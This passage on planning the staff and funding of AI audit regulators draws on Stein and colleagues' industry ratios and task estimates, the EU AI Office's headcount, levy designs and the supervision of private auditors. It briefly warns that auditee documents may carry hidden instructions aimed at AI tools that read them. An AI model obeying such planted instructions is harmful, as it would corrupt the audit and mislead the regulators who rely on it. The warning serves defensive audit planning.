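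An AI tool's error rate in one audit may not apply to the next, because the documents and questions differ, so the team should measure it each time. Suppose the authority wants to know how many of the logistics company's 5,000 applicants had CVs that the file converter damaged. One person comparing each original with its extracted text, at two minutes per CV, would need about 22 working days. Instead, an AI tool compares all 5,000 and flags 1,100. A person then checks the flagged CVs and a random 300 of the other 3,900, which takes about six days.

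| | Read by a person | Damaged CVs found |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 1,100 of 1,100 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 300 of 3,900 | 8 |

The tool was wrong about 200 of the CVs it flagged, but the person has already corrected those errors. The sample suggests it also missed about 104 damaged CVs (8/300 × 3,900), with a likely range of roughly 50 to 200. The authority can report about 1,000 affected applicants and state the uncertainty, but it should also compare the tool's misses for men and women, because a tool that overlooked more of the women's damaged CVs would make the converter look fairer than it was.

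AI can also write the code for replaying applications. The data scientist should run that code first on an invented file with a known impact ratio, then on the real records. The team should also be careful with the auditee's documents, which may contain hidden instructions to any AI that reads them. If the auditee supplies the AI tool, as OpenAI did for its investigators, the team should repeat a sample of the work with another company's model.

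Interviews and site visits still need people, because they can notice when a recruiter hesitates before answering or ignores the manual. A person also has to decide whether the company's explanation for a gap is good enough, and defend that decision if the company's lawyers challenge it.

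## How many staff a regulator needs

The audit of the logistics company's hiring tool took 69 working days. Before a regulator can ask for a budget, it has to estimate how many such audits it will do each year and how many people they will require. It can look at how many auditors the state employs in other risky industries, or list the tasks and add up the time. Stein and colleagues tried both methods for general-purpose models. Their numbers are rough, but their calculations are detailed enough for others to check and adapt to ordinary systems.

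### Comparison with other industries

For each industry, Stein and colleagues counted the public employees who collect or judge audit evidence and divided the total by the industry's yearly revenue. They then applied the ratio to the American generative AI industry, which had revenue of $25 billion in 2024. The staff numbers are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time employees count as one.

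| What the state audits | Staff | Revenue used, $ billion | Staff per $ billion | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | 0.36 | 66.7 | 1,667 | 40–60% |
| Aircraft | 1,822 | 63 | 28.9 | 723 | 70–90% |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 11 | 0.81 | 13.6 | 340 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 185 | 6.5 | 164 | 70–90% |
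| Radio devices | 8 | 33.5 | 0.24 | 6 | 20–40% |
| Ratings of financial securities | 30 | 161 | 0.19 | 5 | 0–20% |
| Company accounts | 2 | 145 | 0.01 | Under 1 | 70–90% |

The paper rounds the results into ranges, such as 600 to 900 for aviation. It concludes that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States will need hundreds of auditing staff if advanced AI remains as critical, and as concentrated in a few companies, as aviation or nuclear power.

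The staff counts depend on many assumptions. The Federal Aviation Administration had 5,140 people in its flight standards service, which has three areas of responsibility. Stein and colleagues assumed that a third of them worked on certification, inspection and similar activities, and subtracted a fifth of that third for enforcement. They then added a third of the 1,354 people in aircraft certification to the remaining 1,370, again assuming an even split of staff between tasks. The true number could easily be several hundred higher or lower.

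The nuclear figure is the least reliable. The paper lists 36 staff and revenue of $0.36 billion, which gives 100 staff per billion dollars, not 66.7. Using 100 would raise the AI estimate from 1,667 to 2,500. But only 12 of the 36 support the cybersecurity programme. According to the paper, the other 24 work on checks that workers are fit for duty and on mock attacks on plants. Counting only the 12 lowers the ratio to 33 and the AI estimate to 833.

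#### How many of the staff are technical

Stein and colleagues counted a job as technical if the agency described it as specialist, and they estimated several of the shares of technical staff from careers pages. They estimated 86% for company accounts, for example, because six of the seven kinds of job advertised were technical. They found that agencies that examine complex products themselves employ mostly specialists, while those that supervise private auditors can use more generalists. Company accounts and power grids don't fit that pattern, so it is a loose guide at best.

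The data scientists, security specialist, social scientist and recruitment expert worked 31 of the 69 days spent on the hiring tool audit, or 45%. This share is well below the one in aviation because much of the work was obtaining records and dealing with the two firms' replies. A unit that tests general-purpose models would need a much higher share.

Some regulators have hardly anyone to make routine checks. Stein and colleagues reproduce a 2019 count by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo of the lawyers at each agency and the employees who monitor companies. Monitors made up 98% of the combined total at the Food and Drug Administration, 53% at the Securities and Exchange Commission and 3% at the Federal Trade Commission. The share was zero at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal law on discrimination in hiring. Such an agency can bring a case against an employer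 after a complaint, but it would have to build an inspection team from scratch.

#### Why revenue is a poor measure of the work

AI revenue has grown several times over since early 2024, although the total depends on whether one counts chips, cloud computing and ordinary software with AI features. At an assumed revenue of $100 billion, the medical-device ratio gives 654 staff and the aviation ratio gives 2,892. At $250 billion, they give 1,635 and 7,230. The audit work has not grown nearly as fast. If the same five developers sell four times as many subscriptions to the same models, the regulator has no more models to test. Stein and colleagues caution that demand for audits does not necessarily rise with the size of the industry.

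Prices cause a similar problem. Suppose 500 hiring tools earn their providers $2 million each, or $1 billion in total. The medical-device ratio would give a regulator 7 staff and the aviation ratio 29. If competition halved the price of the tools, the regulator would lose half its staff, even though the tools would still reject as many applicants.

The estimate also depends on whose revenue is counted. For nuclear plants, the paper used sales of nuclear cybersecurity products rather than electricity sales. If the plants sold $30 billion of electricity a year, the same 36 staff would come to 1.2 per billion dollars, and the AI industry would need 30 auditors instead of 1,667.

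A comparison with other regulators is still useful for judging whether a staffing request is extravagant. The United States employs more than a thousand people to audit aircraft and another thousand to audit medical devices, so a few hundred for advanced AI would not be unusual. But a regulator can't use the comparison to decide whether to ask for 200 or 600.

### Counting the work

For their second method, Stein and colleagues asked experts how many people each part of an audit would need, and for how long. Eleven replied: three from AI companies, three from regulators' audit teams, two from universities and three from nonprofits. Their estimates date from the first half of 2024 and are for general-purpose models, so they are only approximate for hiring tools. The simplest part to audit is the company's governance.

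| Task | People and time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Document roles, internal procedures, handling of complaints and user manual | 1 for 2–8 weeks | 2–8 |
| Document risks, safeguards and emergency procedures | 1 for 1–4 weeks | 1–4 |
| Judge the evidence and make recommendations | Under 1 for 1–2 weeks | 1–2 |
| Organise meetings and conduct interviews | 0.5–1 for 2–4 weeks | 1–4 |
| Update the documents after the findings | Under 1 for 1–2 weeks | 1–2 |
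| Total | | 6–20 |

The last column counts "under 1" as one person, which makes the total slightly too high. The number of staff is then

staff = systems × person-weeks per audit / (years between audits × working weeks in a year).

Suppose a regulator has 500 systems on its register and audits each one every three years. After holidays, illness and training, an employee works about 42 weeks a year. The regulator needs between

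500 × 6 / (3 × 42) = 24 and 500 × 20 / (3 × 42) = 79

full-time staff, before it tests a single model. The hiring audit took 69 days, or 13.8 weeks, which gives 55 staff. That plan included tests of the tool and still falls within the range for governance alone, because comparing selection rates and replaying CVs takes little time.

The number of staff needed depends heavily on the regulator's choices. Each row below changes one assumption in the example of 500 systems and a three-year cycle.

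| Change | Person-weeks per audit | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6–20 | 24–79 |
| Audit every year | 6–20 | 71–238 |
| Audit every five years | 6–20 | 14–48 |
| 100 systems | 6–20 | 5–16 |
| 2,000 systems | 6–20 | 95–317 |
| Companies write all the documents, and the regulator only judges them and holds interviews | 2–6 | 8–24 |
| Add an audit of the training data | 17–58 | 67–230 |
| Add expert adversarial testing | 46–420 | 183–1,667 |

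The rows for training data and adversarial testing count a month as four weeks. The saving in the row where companies write the documents is real, because EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to write their own technical documentation. But an auditor who only reads that documentation may miss what it leaves out.

The ranges seem too wide. Each expert estimate is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the right answer, but adding up the low ends assumes that every task in an audit goes quickly, when usually some will go quickly and others slowly. The extremes are more plausible when one cause, such as an uncooperative company, slows every task.

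The count leaves out managers and the staff needed to handle complaints, incident reports, and the orders and retests that follow a bad finding. A regulator can save staff by inspecting a random sample instead of auditing every system in turn, but a system outside the sample may then go unexamined for many years.

#### What testing a general-purpose model adds

In expert adversarial testing, specialists spend long periods trying to make a model do something dangerous, such as help someone build a biological weapon. The experts estimated that this would take 10 to 100 people for a month. Their estimate was for one to three years after 2024 and assumed that AI audits would prove highly critical. They gave the same range for three other kinds of test.

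| Part of the evaluation of one model | Person-weeks |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | 4–8 |
| Standard benchmarks | 3–8 |
| Expert adversarial testing | 40–400 |
| Drawing out dangerous abilities and tendencies with extra software | 40–400 |
| Experiments on how people use the model, and monitoring of real use | 40–400 |
| Studies of the model's effects on society | 40–400 |
| Judging the results and managing the project | 20–100 |
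| Total | 187–1,716 |

The four open-ended kinds of test make up 86% of the total at the low end and 93% at the high end. The benchmarks that developers often publish take at most eight person-weeks. A regulator that did everything in the table for ten models a year would need 45 to 409 staff. If it did only one of the four open-ended tests on each model and relied on the company or outside researchers for the other three, it would need 16 to 123.

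A major update counts as another model under this method, so ten models a year could mean five developers with two releases each. The number of staff needed also depends on what they test for. Stein and colleagues expect one threat to need up to a dozen auditors, so a team of 100 makes sense only if it covers many threats. AI tools can now do some of the work, which the 2024 estimates could not fully reflect, but newer models also have more abilities to test.

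A regulator of ordinary systems can plan its staffing fairly well once it knows how many systems it oversees and how often it wants to audit them. A regulator of general-purpose models should first decide which dangers its own staff will test for, because that decision affects its budget more than any other.

### Actual staffing and calls for more

The European Commission's AI Office, which has more than 140 staff, is the best-documented example. The Commission says these include technology specialists, lawyers and administrative assistants, so the number who can test a model is much smaller. The safety unit has about 40 people, or 36 by the lowest count. They have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández.

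In November 2025 the Office wanted another 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out systems under supervision, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. On 31 July 2026, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was expanding by 38 people. These plans may well overlap with each other and with the 40 or so posts that the European Commission advertised for 2027, so a total of about 131 new staff probably counts some posts twice.

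#### The proposals for 160 and 200

In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the Office's compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 staff, according to Transformer. The two units had 71 when enforcement began. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech website, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter.

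Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff covers only the supervision of general-purpose models, so the safety unit, with 40 staff, is a better comparison than the whole Office, which has more than 140. To reach 160 in four years, the unit would need a net gain of 30 people a year. The entire Office gained only about 15 between autumn 2025 and mid-2026.

The task estimates give a rough check on these proposals. A unit of 36 people has 1,512 person-weeks a year. If it did nothing else, it could fully evaluate about eight models a year at the low end of the estimates, but less than one at the high end. With 160 people, it could evaluate 3 to 35. At ten models a year, 160 staff could run one open-ended test on each model even at the high end, but not all four. Pour Demain's number is therefore reasonable for a regulator that does some of its own testing and checks the rest. Voss's 200 is harder to test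 this way because it includes the compliance unit, whose work is largely documents and legal questions.

Both proposals could also be too low. The July 2026 amendments made the AI Office responsible for many AI systems as well as models, and Christoph points out that these duties worsen its shortage of resources. AI agents may also need checks more often than every three years. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that occasional oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents or intervene in what they do, and that governing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments currently struggle to provide. In the formula, more frequent checks raise the number of staff needed just as more systems do. Four checks a year, each taking half a person-week, would add 2 person-weeks per agent, or 24 staff for 500 agents.

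#### National authorities

National authorities are harder to compare, partly because many of them are departments of larger regulators. Germany plans to give the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates energy and telecommunications networks, while Spain has created a separate AI agency. A new agency has to hire all its own lawyers and security specialists, but a department can borrow them from the rest of its organisation, so a count of the department's AI staff understates what it can do.

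The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees AI used by the EU's own institutions, is a small authority with several jobs. Most of its work concerns data protection, and it employed about 120 people when it began recruiting for its AI unit. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) sought legal officers with experience of market surveillance or regulation, and policy officers who knew about regulation or AI. Neither role was for a data scientist, so the unit would need technical help from elsewhere to replay a system's decisions.

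A small country can do useful work with the four permanent employees suggested earlier: a lead auditor, a lawyer, an evidence manager and a data scientist. The hiring audit took 18 days of the lead auditor's time, more than anyone else's on the team. With 210 working days a year, the lead auditor could run 11 such audits a year, or 33 over a three-year cycle. Each audit would also need 14 days from other specialists, whom the authority could hire or borrow. A country with 100 high-risk systems would need about three of these teams, unless it audited less often.

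### Who should pay

Suppose each employee costs a regulator €120,000 a year, including an office and computers. The 55 staff who audit 500 systems every three years would cost €6.6 million a year. That is €13,200 for each system on the register, or about €40,000 for each of the year's 167 audits.

| Who pays | Advantage | Danger | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Companies have no hold over the budget | A government can cut the budget to save money or to protect a company | A budget fixed for several years |
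| The industry, through a yearly levy | The budget can grow with the number of systems | The regulator may depend on a few large companies | A payment set by law, with no say over how the regulator spends it |
| Each company, when the regulator audits it | Companies that need more work pay more | Companies press for short audits, and the regulator earns more from long ones | A fixed fee for each kind of audit |

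The AI Office shows the weakness of relying on a public budget. Its recruitment plans for 2027 depend partly on negotiations over the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the European Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. Regulators need more stable funding than this because an audit can take months and the enforcement case that follows can take years.

A levy avoids that problem, but a flat €13,200 would take 6.6% of the income of a provider with sales of €200,000 while hardly affecting a large one. If the 500 systems had total sales of €1 billion, a levy of 0.66% of sales would raise the same €6.6 million, and the small provider would pay €1,320. The EU already charges very large online platforms a supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act, but caps it at a share of their worldwide profit, so a platform that makes a loss can pay nothing. That cap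 would work badly for AI, because a developer can run a widely used model for years before making a profit.

Companies will challenge a levy if they can. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting Meta's and TikTok's fees because the Commission had set out its method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act. A legislature that wants a levy on AI companies should write the formula into the law itself.

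Charging companies for each audit has a long history. The American nuclear regulator bills plants by the hour for inspections and raises most of the rest of its budget through yearly fees. This doesn't create the conflict of interest that Gujarat's old auditors had, because a plant can't dismiss the regulator and hire another. But an hourly rate gives a company a reason to dispute every extra day, which is a problem when auditors may have to follow an unexpected lead. Charging only the companies found in breach would be worse, because the regulator would need to find breaches to pay its staff, and for the same reason fines should go to the treasury rather than to the regulator.

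Stein and colleagues recommend a mixture of public money and industry fees. For a regulator of ordinary systems, taxes could fund the permanent team, which is needed however many systems are registered, and a levy could fund the audits. In a bad year for the industry, the regulator would then do fewer audits but keep its lead auditor and its lawyer.

### A small regulator that supervises private auditors

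A regulator could avoid employing 55 auditors by requiring private firms to do the audits. The comparison between industries seems to support this, since company accounts require only two public employees for an industry with revenue of $145 billion. Private firms can also hire faster when the number of systems suddenly grows.

Those two people, however, work at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Stein and colleagues counted them because they handle board appointments and approve the budget for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a separate body that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The board had roughly 900 employees in 2024. Including them raises the ratio from 0.01 to about 6.2 staff per billion dollars, almost the same as for medical devices, so private auditors had not removed the need for a large supervisor.

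The work of supervising AI auditors can be estimated in the same way as the work of auditing. The table assumes that private firms audit the 500 systems every three years, or 167 audits a year, and that the regulator assigns the auditors and rechecks a random fifth of their work. A recheck takes 28 days, the time spent in the hiring audit on requesting and logging the records, calculating the selection rates and running the tests.

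| Regulator's task | Amount of work in a year | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Read every report | 167 reports at 2 days each | 334 |
| Recheck a random fifth of the audits | 33 audits at 28 days each | 924 |
| Inspect the audit firms | 12 firms at 15 days each | 180 |
| Assign auditors, check for conflicts of interest and pay the fees | One full-time employee | 210 |
| Order repairs and retest after bad findings | 42 cases at 20 days each | 840 |
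| Total | | 2,488 |

At 210 working days a year, this comes to 12 staff, about a fifth of the 59 a regulator would need if it did all the audits itself, including the four who deal with bad findings. But the private firms would still have to employ 55 auditors, which brings the total to 67. The extra eight people are needed to check the private auditors' work. The companies' audit fees would also have to cover the firms' profits.

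The saving depends on the private audits being reliable. If the rechecks suggest that a fifth of all audits are unreliable, the regulator won't know which of the 134 it hasn't rechecked are affected. Rechecking them all would take another 3,752 days, or 18 more staff, bringing the small regulator's total to 30. This could easily happen in a new market for AI audits. The regulator should start by rechecking more than a fifth of audits and reduce the share only when the results justify it.

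The regulator also has to keep staff who can do a whole audit themselves, since someone who has never replayed an application will struggle to judge whether a private auditor did it properly. It could reserve some audits for its own staff each year. Ten hiring audits would take 690 staff days, a year's work for a little over three full-time employees, and would give the regulator a standard for judging the private firms.

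The arrangement suits hiring tools much better than the most capable general-purpose models. With ten models a year, a random fifth is only two, and an error in one of the other eight could be far more serious than a wrong selection rate. Expert testing also takes a lot of work to recheck. Repeating just the adversarial tests on two models would take 80 to 800 person-weeks, or 2 to 19 staff with the same rare skills as the original testers.

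For this kind of work, Stein and colleagues think the regulator may need some spare capacity for months when several new models appear at once. They suggest a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, whom the regulator could call on quickly under contracts agreed in advance. If 100 experts each worked two weeks a year, they would provide 200 person-weeks, about as much as five full-time employees. The regulator would still need permanent staff to plan the tests, check the experts for conflicts of interest and decide what the results mean.
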